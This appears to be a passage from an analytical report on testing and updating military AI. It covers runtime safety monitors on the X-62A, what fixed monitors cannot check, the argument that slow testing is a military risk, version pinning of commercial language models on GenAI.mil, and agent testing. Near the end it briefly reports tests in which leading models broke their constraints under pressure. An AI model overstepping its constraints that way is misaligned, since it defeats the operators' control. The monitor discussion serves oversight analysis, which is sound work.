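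In 2023 the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reported that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during these fights, but he gave no figure for how often the automatic trips disengaged it. DARPA (2023) had found no major problems in the earlier flights but some differences from the simulations, which supports testing each new version in flight.

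The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that these flights were all "low risk", no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. The Air Force laboratory also credited the safety trips for its rapid updates. Both have an interest in promoting the aircraft, but their account is plausible because the case for safe flight no longer depended on the new weights. The X-62A is good evidence that a fixed monitor can make frequent changes to a learned pilot acceptable on a test range. The evidence for the drone is weaker because it has no human aboard to take over once the monitor has steadied it.

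A later experiment came closer to what the drone would need. In September 2024 Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on the X-62A that blends the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command

The monitor predicts the recovery path and finds h, the smallest safety margin along it. It then sets λ to e^(−βh), where engineers choose the constant β. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the monitor has control.

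A human pilot flew under the monitor and deliberately tried to break its limits in 14 tests over five flights. The monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside a boundary on the map. The force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model. The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit.

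By the earlier formula for flights without a failure, 14 successes would show only about 85% reliability at 90% confidence. A mathematical proof that the monitor keeps the aircraft within its limits is stronger evidence, but it assumes a simplified aircraft and no wind. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that kept a neural network within its limits, though only in a simulation of the X-62A.

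*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A did not yet combine its learned pilots with real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. It also described plans for AIR, a programme to study air combat with several AI agents, incomplete information and drift. The Air Force has since addressed part of this criticism. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent on the X-62A had flown manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*.

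In April an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). In a parallel project, the school installed another supplier's agent and tested stronger rules to keep it within limits the operator set (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power.

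### What a fixed monitor cannot check

Live sensors make tests on the X-62A more realistic, but they also introduce a kind of error that its safety trips were not built to catch. If an agent mistook one aircraft for another, it could intercept the wrong one without exceeding any limit on height, speed or g-force.

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure the relevant quantity without relying on the model it supervises.

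| Limit | What the monitor must know | Can a fixed monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 100 metres | Height above the ground | Yes, with a working altimeter |
| Stay below a set speed | Airspeed | Yes |
| Stay inside an area on the map | Position | Yes, unless jamming or false signals corrupt the position |
| Keep away from other aircraft | Their positions and speeds | Only if it can detect them |
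| Attack only tanks | What the vehicle is | Only if it can recognise tanks itself |

To enforce the last limit, the army could give the monitor its own recognition model and allow an attack only when both models classify the target as a tank. Suppose each model mistakes one bus in 100 for a tank. If their errors are independent, both will misclassify one bus in 10,000. If they share half their errors, perhaps because developers trained them on the same pictures, both will misclassify roughly one in 200.

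A second model used as a monitor would also have to stay fixed for its test evidence to remain valid. Once the enemy fits cages to its tanks, the monitor may stop recognising the tanks and block attacks on real targets. The army would then want to retrain the monitor, but that would invalidate its test evidence, which is the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

Zheng and colleagues point out that errors in perception carry over into the picture of the world that a monitor uses. They recommend that a recognition model report "unknown" when it is too uncertain, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. This does not help when the model misclassifies a bus as a tank with high confidence. A drone can therefore obey every limit on its flight and still attack the wrong vehicle, so the Department of Defense guidebook goes too far when it claims that runtime assurance "ensures the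 ethical deployment of autonomous systems" by enforcing set limits.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks in combat. Climbing to a safe height may expose the drone to air defences, and an enemy who works out its minimum height can fly small aircraft below it. Changing the limit in response would require retesting the monitor.

Limits on where the drone may attack can still make recognition errors less harmful. Suppose version 2 mistakes 12 in 1,000 buses for tanks, as in the example on legal review, and the drone would normally encounter 1,000 buses in a month. If a fixed boundary keeps it away from 950 of them, the expected number of mistaken attacks falls from 12 to 0.6. This holds only while those 950 buses stay outside the boundary and the error rate remains at 12 in 1,000. The monitor can't check either condition, so the army would still need current information about civilian traffic and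 a new recognition test for each set of weights.

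## The argument that slow testing is itself a military risk

Some officials and advisers argue that slow testing can do more harm than the faults it is meant to catch, because crews fly with the old weights until testers finish testing the new ones. If snow has cut the drone's recall from 85% to 60%, crews miss 25 more of every 100 tanks than they did in summer, and a four-week test prolongs this by four weeks.

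### The premises and who holds them

The argument has four premises:

1. Enemies change their equipment and tactics within weeks.
2. A model that stays the same loses value as they do.
3. Testing delays the update that would restore this value.
4. The delay costs an army more than the faults that testing would have caught.

An army that accepts all four claims should test less before each release. Another army could agree that enemies adapt quickly and that testing takes time, but still test as much as before because it thinks the faults would do more harm than the delay.

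The best-known version comes from *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), a study that the Defense Innovation Board wrote for Congress. It called speed and cycle time the most important metrics for managing software, and warned that slow development exposes troops to "unacceptable risk" by keeping useful tools from them. An appendix, the Defense Innovation Board's *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019), said the Pentagon should deploy software at least as fast as its adversaries can change tactics. On visits to programmes, the Board's members found that testing and certification almost always came last, as separate steps (Defense Innovation Board, *DIB SWAP Program Visits Questions and Observations*, 2019). They wanted to make testing part of continuous delivery, not to reduce it.

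By 2025 the argument had support inside and outside the Pentagon. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) mentions Hegseth's March 2025 software memorandum and a report in which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, judged American procurement too slow for modern technology.

Hegseth went further in the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, telling senior leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy, asked for new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. He also called for the removal of "blockers", including those to testing and certification. He probably meant that the testing rules are themselves in the way, since the same sentence goes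 on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the wording could also mean helping testers, for example by giving them more ranges. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (C. Todd Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

Hegseth did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended. The public text of the strategy gives no estimate of either risk, so its comparison of the two is unsupported. The strategy calls for measures of speed, use and effect on the mission, but not for a count of faults.

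The Defense Innovation Board's own work gives less support to fast releases for the drone than its slogans suggest. In a guide to software metrics, the Board treated custom software for specialised hardware, such as target tracking in a ship's radar, as a separate category. Such software needs extensive analysis and testing, in simulation and on ground rigs, before deployment because it must be safe and able to tell targets apart. A model that runs on a drone's onboard computer and picks out tanks is much more like that radar software than like Jigsaw, the refuelling planner.

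### How soon a model goes out of date

The war in Ukraine is the usual evidence that enemies adapt within weeks. Sofia and colleagues conclude from it that rapid changes to software, including how autonomous systems behave, can affect battlefield results within months instead of years. Citing a European Union defence industry roadmap, they say that AI-enabled drone navigation has substantially improved missions. This is reasonable evidence that slow updating hurts, but a policy roadmap is a weak source for how fast the enemy responds. Better evidence would be how many weeks each version of a drone's software remained useful before Russian jamming or camouflage defeated it.

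A four-week test uses up all of an update's useful life if the enemy responds in four weeks, a third if the response takes 12 weeks, and a thirteenth if it takes a year. Ukrainian units fight every day, so they may discover some bad updates within days of installing them, while an army at peace would have to wait for an exercise.

European governments have so far responded more modestly. According to Sofia and colleagues, one of the European Union's measures is AGILE, a €115 million fund that aims to award grants within four months and get technology to armed forces within one to three years. That is quick for European procurement, but too slow to help a crew whose model has just stopped working.

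There is better evidence that an unchanged model loses value, and some of it doesn't depend on an enemy. The US Navy searches for mines with underwater drones, which carry models that pick out likely mines in sonar and camera images. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said the Navy needs a different or better-trained model when it moves the drones, because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. He explained this in an account published by Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers.

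A move to different waters is easier to foresee than a change of tactics, though. Thomas Robinson of Domino Data Lab, another supplier, gave the example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that must suddenly find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. He told Reuters that his company's software could have them ready in a week instead of a year (*US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian*, Military Times, 2026). But Iranian mines in that strait were a foreseeable threat. Much of the time pressure in this example comes from starting late, since the Navy could have collected sonar images there in peacetime, then trained and tested a model before it needed one.

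### Project AMMO and the share of delay due to testing

Robinson was describing Project AMMO, the Navy's effort to retrain mine-detection models faster. The Navy and DIU tried the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, they reported that the time to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. A Navy officer quoted by Verdict said the developers had trained the new models against a wider range of threats. In April 2025 Domino won a further $16.5 million, and the project began to expand beyond mines. A year later, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the strait, the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million.

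These figures come from the buyer and its suppliers, and they measure how long an update takes, not how many mines the updated model finds. Even if the figures are somewhat exaggerated, Project AMMO's drop from six months to days is strong evidence that armed forces can retrain models much faster than they used to.

It is much less clear what testing remained. Domino Data Lab says its tools deploy, monitor and govern the models, which leaves the Navy's developers free to improve them. Reuters describes software that tracks how well models perform at sea, identifies failures and sends out corrections. It does not describe a test that a retrained model must pass before a drone carries it, although Pentagon policy requires testers to evaluate the effects of model updates.

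Suppose such a test takes two weeks. When retraining took six months, the test was about 7% of the total wait, and few people would have complained about it. If retraining takes five days, the same test is nearly three-quarters of the wait. The total has still fallen by about 90%, but the test now looks like the main obstacle. This probably explains some of the recent impatience with testers, who may be working at least as fast as before.

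Mine detection also shows that a short test can be careful. The Navy could lay 100 dummy mines on a stretch of seabed, record their positions and send drones over them with each new model. If a model found 90, testers would know its recall there to within about six percentage points either way, perhaps after a day or two at sea. They would have to move the dummies occasionally so that developers didn't fit the model to one stretch of seabed. They also should not shorten the test much further, because a missed mine can sink a ship whose captain thinks the channel is clear.

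Other steps often take longer than testing. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that security authorizations routinely take three to six months or more in all three services it studied. If a programme needs a new authorization for each model, cutting a four-week performance test to two weeks saves much less time than fixing the security process. A factory with a continuous authorization has already removed that wait, so testing will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

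### The Patriot missile in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A software fault had prevented a Patriot air-defence battery from tracking and engaging the missile. Corrected software arrived the next day. The details of the case don't support the argument against testing very well, though it is a clear example of a late update.

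The fault was in how Patriot kept time, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count with limited precision, which left a tiny error that grew the longer the computer ran. Patriot used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and its radar examined only that part of the sky. The prediction was off by 55 metres after eight hours and by 137 metres after about 20 hours, which put the target outside the area the radar examined. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, by which time the error was 687 metres.

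| February 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11th | The Army receives Israeli data showing the error after eight hours |
| 16th | The Army releases corrected software |
| 21st | The Army warns users about "very long run times" but doesn't say how long is too long |
| 25th | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26th | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The Army took five days to analyse the data, correct the program and release it, including any testing. Delivery took another ten days, which officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Saving a day at any stage might have been enough, so less testing could have helped if testing took up one of the first five days. A telephone call telling crews to restart the computer every few hours could also have helped. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, which would have kept the error small without new software.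 Officials gave no such instruction because they presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose its targets.

A longer test before the war, such as leaving one battery switched on for a day, would probably have found the fault. Patriot's designers had expected crews to operate the system for only a few hours in one place, and a test based on that expectation would have missed the problem. The Army ran an endurance test after the deaths.

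Patriot might not have stopped this Scud even with the right software. The project manager claimed success against 70% of Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two of his main documents did not support that figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that some later analyses concluded Patriot may have missed every Scud it fired at.

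In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries instead shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. They had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements by American batteries. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi missiles, and the two against friendly aircraft made up 18% of the total.

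Errors this rare are hard to find by chance. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, or roughly 20,000 for each aircraft lost to Patriot. Testers would need about 47,000 flights without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the true rate was lower than that. Yet operational testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft in a series of tests, presumably because they chose difficult conditions. According to Hawley, the Army did not fully correct the problem in its software upgrades, and the warning did not reach training or tactics. The Defense Science Board also found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

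The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributed the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Crews had learned to trust an automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks, then used it when many friendly aircraft were overhead. Hawley traces part of that trust to 1991, when Patriot's apparent success against Scuds encouraged the Army to react fast and not question the system.

So neither case is a good measure of the harm testing causes or prevents. In both, the Army had evidence of the fault before anyone died and failed to act on it properly. Supporters of faster updates can fairly cite Dhahran as proof that a late correction kills people, but it gives them little reason to cut testing. Misclassification also killed people in 2003, as their opponents can point out, but more tests would have achieved little while the Army neglected the results it already had.

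### An illustrative model of delay and faults

Real figures for this comparison are scarce, so this model uses invented numbers to show what figures the argument would need. Suppose an update raises the drone's recall by 20 percentage points and stays useful until the enemy's next change. One point of recall for one week is a point-week, so a sound update gains 20 point-weeks for each week it stays useful.

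Without testing, the army releases the update at once, with a 20% chance that it has a serious fault. Four weeks of testing reduces that chance to 5%. A faulty update gains nothing and costs L, which is also measured in point-weeks. If p is the chance of a fault, the expected value of an update is:

(1 − p) × 20 × (useful life − delay) − pL

For a useful life of 12 weeks, this gives 192 − 0.2L without testing and 152 − 0.05L with it. Testing is worth more if L exceeds 40/0.15, or about 267.

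| Useful life | Value untested, if L = 0 | Value tested, if L = 0 | Testing pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 64 | 0 | 427 |
| 12 weeks | 192 | 152 | 267 |
| 26 weeks | 416 | 418 | 0 |
| 52 weeks | 832 | 912 | 0 |

If 100 tanks come within the drones' view each week, 267 point-weeks equals 267 missed tanks. An official deciding whether to test a 12-week update should therefore ask whether a serious fault would be worse than missing those tanks. For a model that only draws boxes, the answer could well be no. If a fault might lead armed drones to attack a column of friendly troops, many commanders would say yes, though there is no agreed way to weigh soldiers' lives against missed tanks.

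The results depend heavily on the starting risk. If only 10% of untested updates had a serious fault and testing still reduced this to 5%, testing a 12-week update would be worthwhile only if L exceeded 1,280. A programme with a long record of sound updates therefore has a stronger case for releasing updates quickly than a new one does.

The model also assumes that developers take no more than the four weeks to repair any faults testers find. If they have to drop the faulty update and keep the previous version instead, testing no longer increases the number of sound updates. Testing is then worthwhile only if L exceeds 427, however long the update stays useful. The finding that testing is worthwhile over a year therefore depends as much on quick repairs as on good tests.

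American programmes already collect some of the figures that a real version of this model would need. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* page, programmes on the Software Acquisition Pathway must report measures that include how often they release software, the share of changes that fail and the average time taken to restore service. The last two correspond roughly to p and part of L. But if a programme counts only crashes and outages as failures, it will record a version that misses missile launchers without crashing as a success. It could estimate p better by running its past updates through a full set of recognition tests and counting the bad ones.

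### Objections to releasing faster

Many urgent updates change a system's data about the enemy without giving the system new behaviour. When an enemy fields a new radar, for instance, an aircraft's warning receiver may need only one more entry in its list of known signals. Testers can check, perhaps in a day, that the receiver recognises the new radar and can still tell the old ones apart. If most urgent updates are like this, an army can release them quickly and still take longer to test the rest.

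However, CrowdStrike's outage began with a data update of this sort, so these changes need some testing too. The drone's model also has no list of vehicles to extend. Developers have to retrain it to recognise caged turrets, and that can alter any of its answers. They could perhaps avoid this retraining by using a fixed network that turns each picture into a set of numbers, and a library of labelled reference pictures to compare it with. The drone would give each vehicle the label of the closest reference. Adding ten pictures of caged tanks would then change an answer only where a new picture was closer than all the old ones, and testers could list every stored picture this affected. But this would work only if the fixed network could already represent caged tanks well, and it may represent new camouflage especially badly.

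Critics also point out that a single fault can reach the whole fleet. In the simple model this doesn't change the threshold, because a good update reaches the whole fleet too, so the gain and the loss are both multiplied by 1,000. It does matter when simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread over a year. An army can usually cope if ten of its 1,000 drones fail on any one day, but if all 1,000 share a blind spot and the enemy discovers it, the enemy can wait to exploit it until the morning of an offensive. Staged release limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but it won't reveal a weakness that the enemy is deliberately not exploiting yet. However, drones that all carry the same outdated model also share a blind spot, and the enemy has had longer to find it.

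A serious fault can also make crews stop trusting the drone. Suppose the updated drone normally finds 80% of tanks, and crews refuse to use it for four weeks after it steers at one of their own vehicles. That alone loses 320 point-weeks, more than the threshold for a 12-week update. Supporters of speed can rightly reply that crews will also abandon a drone that keeps missing tanks they can see. But crews usually respond to such misses by relying on the drone a little less, whereas one attack on their own side may be enough for commanders to ground it.

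Harm to alliances and the risk of escalation are harder to quantify. The Tornado that Patriot shot down was British, and a government whose airmen die this way may restrict how its forces operate alongside the Americans. During a crisis, an armed drone that mistakes another country's patrol for a target could start fighting that both governments were trying to avoid, and finding more tanks would not make up for that. A supporter of faster updates might answer that losing a war is also a political disaster, and that an army with outdated models is more likely to lose one.

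That answer is much stronger in wartime than before a war. In peacetime, a four-week delay does little harm because no enemy is exploiting the old model's weaknesses, while a fault could do the most damage. In his strategy, Hegseth nevertheless told officials to weigh risks against each other "as if we were at war". This overstates the harm of delay for an army that is not at war. It would make more sense to set separate rules for peace, crisis and war in advance, including who may switch between them.

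Faster testing could avoid much of the conflict between speed and safety. Suppose a one-week test reduced the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 10%. A 12-week update would then be worth 198 − 0.1L, which is better than releasing it untested whatever the value of L. The four-week test would still be better if L exceeded 920, so an army might use the short test for a model that draws boxes and the long one for a model that chooses targets. The army could also let crews use the update as advice during the long test. If that gave them half the benefit for those four weeks, and operators caught every error, the threshold for the full test would fall from 267 to about 53.

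Ending duplicated work could save some of the time. According to Courtney, each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept or even read another's results. He recommends levels of certification that all the services would recognise. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* describes the office's plan to make testing more agile and efficient. Shared results would help most when two services use a model in similar conditions. The Navy would learn little about how a mine detector performs in the Gulf from tests in the Baltic, no matter who ran them.

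Supporters of speed may suspect that "faster testing" is a way to postpone the choice. A one-week test would probably leave out the crews. But a project office that must report its deployment speed every month, and not its faults, may find it easier to drop a test than to speed it up. If the same report also included how many updates testers stopped, and why, dropped tests would be easier to notice.

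## Commercial models that the supplier replaces every few months

If version 2 of the drone's model performs badly, the army can run version 1 again, look through the training pictures and retrain. A headquarters that drafts its plans with ChatGPT can't do any of this, because OpenAI chooses the training data, holds the weights and decides when a new version replaces the old one. Staff officers may notice only that a prompt that worked in June gives a different answer in September. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not cover generative AI, which includes the large language model that ChatGPT runs on.

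### What a customer can freeze

A program that uses a commercial model usually identifies it by name. Some names always refer to the supplier's newest version, while others refer to one dated version. Specifying a dated version, known as version pinning, is the closest a customer can come to a fixed configuration. Suppose a logistics staff builds a tool that checks transport requests against supply records. With a pinned model, testers can run 500 old requests through both the current version and its successor, and switch only when they are satisfied with the results.

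Pinning fixes the model's weights, but not necessarily the hidden instructions a supplier may add to each prompt (the system prompt) or the filters it may apply to the answers. Changing either can alter the tool's answers while the model's version stays the same. Under rules from the White House budget office, a company that sells another developer's model may have to disclose such instructions and filters, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

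In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract guidance to apply these rules, which concern factual accuracy and political neutrality. Depending on a system's use and risk, buyers may ask about training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice that a model's answer appears to break the rules. A list of what changed between two versions would help testers more, but neither account mentions a duty to supply one. According to the guidance, what a contractor can disclose depends on its relationship with the model's developer, so a reseller may have no such list to give.

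Pins also expire, because suppliers schedule old versions for retirement to free computers for newer ones. If a supplier retires each version 12 months after release and testing takes three months, the logistics staff get nine months of use. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, so the supplier could retire the version before anyone had permission to use it. A standing authorization for the whole platform would avoid that wait, but the staff would still have to test a successor every year.

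The customer has more control over a model on an isolated classified network, because the supplier can't reach it over the internet. A new version arrives only when somebody brings it in, much as Kessel Run's developers carried code on CDs. If the contract lets the government keep a copy of the weights, testers could use the same version for years, even if the copy is sealed so that they can run it but not inspect it. But somebody has to bring in corrections too, and the computers need accreditation. According to War on the Rocks, this takes six to 18 months for Pentagon-owned computing facilities, and more than two years for classified or complex systems.

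A customer can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. According to the same essay, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over contract limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled against the department in August, and litigation continued into October. Testers could infer little about another company's model in the same role from what they had learned about Claude's targets.

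### The 30-day order

In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that the Department of War "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The arrangement only has to be one that "enables" deployment, so officials could presumably still hold back a model that tested badly. But a company can win a contract partly by delivering quickly, and the strategy sets no criterion for keeping an old version available while testers examine the new one.

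If three suppliers each release four versions a year and testers need the full 30 days for each version, one team will be busy for 360 days. According to War on the Rocks, in May the department raised the number of companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. At the same rate, eight companies would release 32 versions a year.

Testers may not get the full 30 days, because the period starts when the public gets the model. If adapting it for government computers and checking its security takes 20 days, ten remain for trying it on military work. Suppliers could relieve much of this time pressure by giving testers each version a month before its public release.

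### The record on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. It is intended for more than three million military and civilian staff and handles sensitive but unclassified work. The strategy made it one of seven projects meant to set the pace for the rest of the department, so its record is a reasonable first check on the 30-day order.

When GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok would soon follow. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the platform in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but on 2 July new models were still only planned (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

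| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth signs the strategy with the 30-day order |
| 9 February | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will join the platform |
| 16 June | OpenAI expects to arrive in early July |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok arrive; Claude is still absent |

ChatGPT therefore arrived 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and about eight weeks after the date the company gave in June. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes "months" of that time to security testing. A former official said in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) that the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) take part in such testing. Neither article gives a start date for the testing, so it is unclear how many of the 203 days it took.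 Contracts and engineering probably took some of that time.

This delay may not mean that the department missed the 30-day target, because the target applies to each model and ChatGPT is a product that can run on many models in turn. If ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil with a model OpenAI had released in mid-August, the department met the target despite the seven-month wait. Connecting a new supplier may also be a one-time job that takes months, after which new versions could follow in days.

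MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes department announcements that name products and features but no model versions, so outsiders can't check which version is in use. Grok, for instance, has "auto", "fast" and "expert" modes. If "auto" chooses how to process each question, as the name suggests, it may handle the same question differently for two officers. Publishing a version number and a date for every change would take almost no effort, and without them a unit can't match a test result to the model it is using.

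The platform had attracted more than 1.7 million users by the end of August, and the Navy had ordered its organisations to move to it by 30 April. In May the department told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to produce an exercise operations order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That is impressive if the order was as good as usual, but the Military Times report of the claim includes no comparison of errors.

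Units are also building their own tools on these models. An Army captain said in November that his team had worked with the 101st Airborne Division to build an AI tool that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His task force builds such tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and other platforms. When a supplier replaces a model, every tool that depends on it needs its own regression test. A central office that tests only ordinary chat would not notice if one of these tools began skipping a step.

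### Secure models and useful models

ChatGPT and Grok are both accredited at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud-security standard for sensitive unclassified data. An officer can therefore put a unit's supply records into ChatGPT with some confidence that they will stay inside the government's system, but the accreditation doesn't cover whether the model adds the records up correctly.

The department relies on suppliers' benchmarks for that kind of evidence, which an essay in War on the Rocks calls a "rent-a-bench" model. Even an honest benchmark can be a poor guide to military work. According to the essay, leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on one benchmark, HalluLens. Suppliers may have since replaced some of those models, but with a range that wide, a logistics officer can learn very little from an average score about how a model will handle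 transport requests.

Independent figures are scarce. The latest public results for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The CDAO's JATIC tools are mainly for image models. CDAO officials told auditors they had been working on guidance for generative AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, but the division responsible had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

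Newer government evaluations also mostly concern security. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out compulsory approval before release, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. MeriTalk reports that a separate presidential memorandum that month asked for plans for an AI test range for national security work, but only if Congress provides the money.

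| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 5 accreditation | The platform protects sensitive data | Whether the answers are right |
| Supplier's benchmark | Average performance on the chosen questions | Performance on a unit's own work |
| Classified cyber benchmark | What the model could do in a cyber operation | Whether staff can rely on it |
| Trial with staff on real tasks | Whether this version helps with this job | Whether the next version will |

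Only the trial with staff comes close to an operational test, and a small one is feasible. The logistics staff could keep 500 past transport requests with answers that experts have checked, run each new version on them, and have a few officers use it for a day. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays within the government's environment and doesn't train its public or commercial models, so testers can reuse the requests with less risk that a future version has been trained on the answers.

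### The case for replacing models quickly

Hegseth has good reason to be impatient. New language models have often been much better than the ones they replace, and a supplier may have fixed a fault that users reported. An office that spends a year approving a model could end up with one that makes twice as many errors as the version its staff use at home. The supplier will also probably fix security flaws first in its newest version.

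But a better model still loses some abilities. In every update that Sheng and Lu measured, the newer model failed at least 8% of the problems that the older one had solved in one set of programming problems. Suppose the logistics tool handles 800 of 1,000 requests correctly, and its successor loses 8% of those but gains 144 others. The successor handles 880 correctly, so the staff should want it. But it will also get 64 requests wrong that they had learned to trust the tool with. If those include questions about the rules for moving ammunition, the army should keep the old version for ammunition until somebody fixes the new one.

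More capable models don't necessarily behave more safely either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which many leading models broke their constraints when the task put them under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

Fast replacement seems right for models that draft documents an officer will read anyway, with a short regression test and a way to return to the old version. If a tool's output goes straight into orders or targeting, the old and new versions both need to be available long enough for a proper comparison. The Pentagon could make that overlap a buying criterion alongside the 30-day criterion. Having several suppliers on one platform only partly substitutes for the overlap, because an officer who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini gets a third model with its own errors.

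### A system that chooses its own sources

Both versions of the logistics tool at least receive the same 500 requests. Testers lose this common set of inputs when they test an AI agent, which combines a model with a memory, tools such as databases and sensors, and a control program that lets it take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing", but it is unclear exactly what the testers would be testing.

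Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and looked for the assumptions behind them. They found eight assumptions that agents weaken, including that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. They reasoned from how agents work and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may have solved problems that remain open in public documents.

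One of their examples is a system that maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group. It combines data from radar, airborne surveillance and submarines' acoustic sensors with reports from allies. When it classifies part of the picture as incomplete, it selects which of these sources to query.

Suppose testers want to know how rough seas affect the system. In calm weather it consults an aircraft for 80% of unknown ships and relies on allied reports for the rest. It correctly identifies 90% of ships with the aircraft and 60% with the reports, or 84% overall. In rough seas it consults the aircraft for only 30% of ships. Its success rate falls to 80% with the aircraft and stays at 60% with the reports, so its overall rate falls to 66%.

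The score fell by 18 points in this weather, apparently eight because of poorer information and ten because of the system's own choice of sources. The system would have scored 76% if it had kept consulting the aircraft on 80% of the ships. The navy would need better sensors to recover the eight points and a change in how the system chooses sources to recover the ten. Testers need a log of every source the system consulted to separate the two effects. The split is still only an estimate, because the system may reserve the aircraft for the ships that are hardest to identify.

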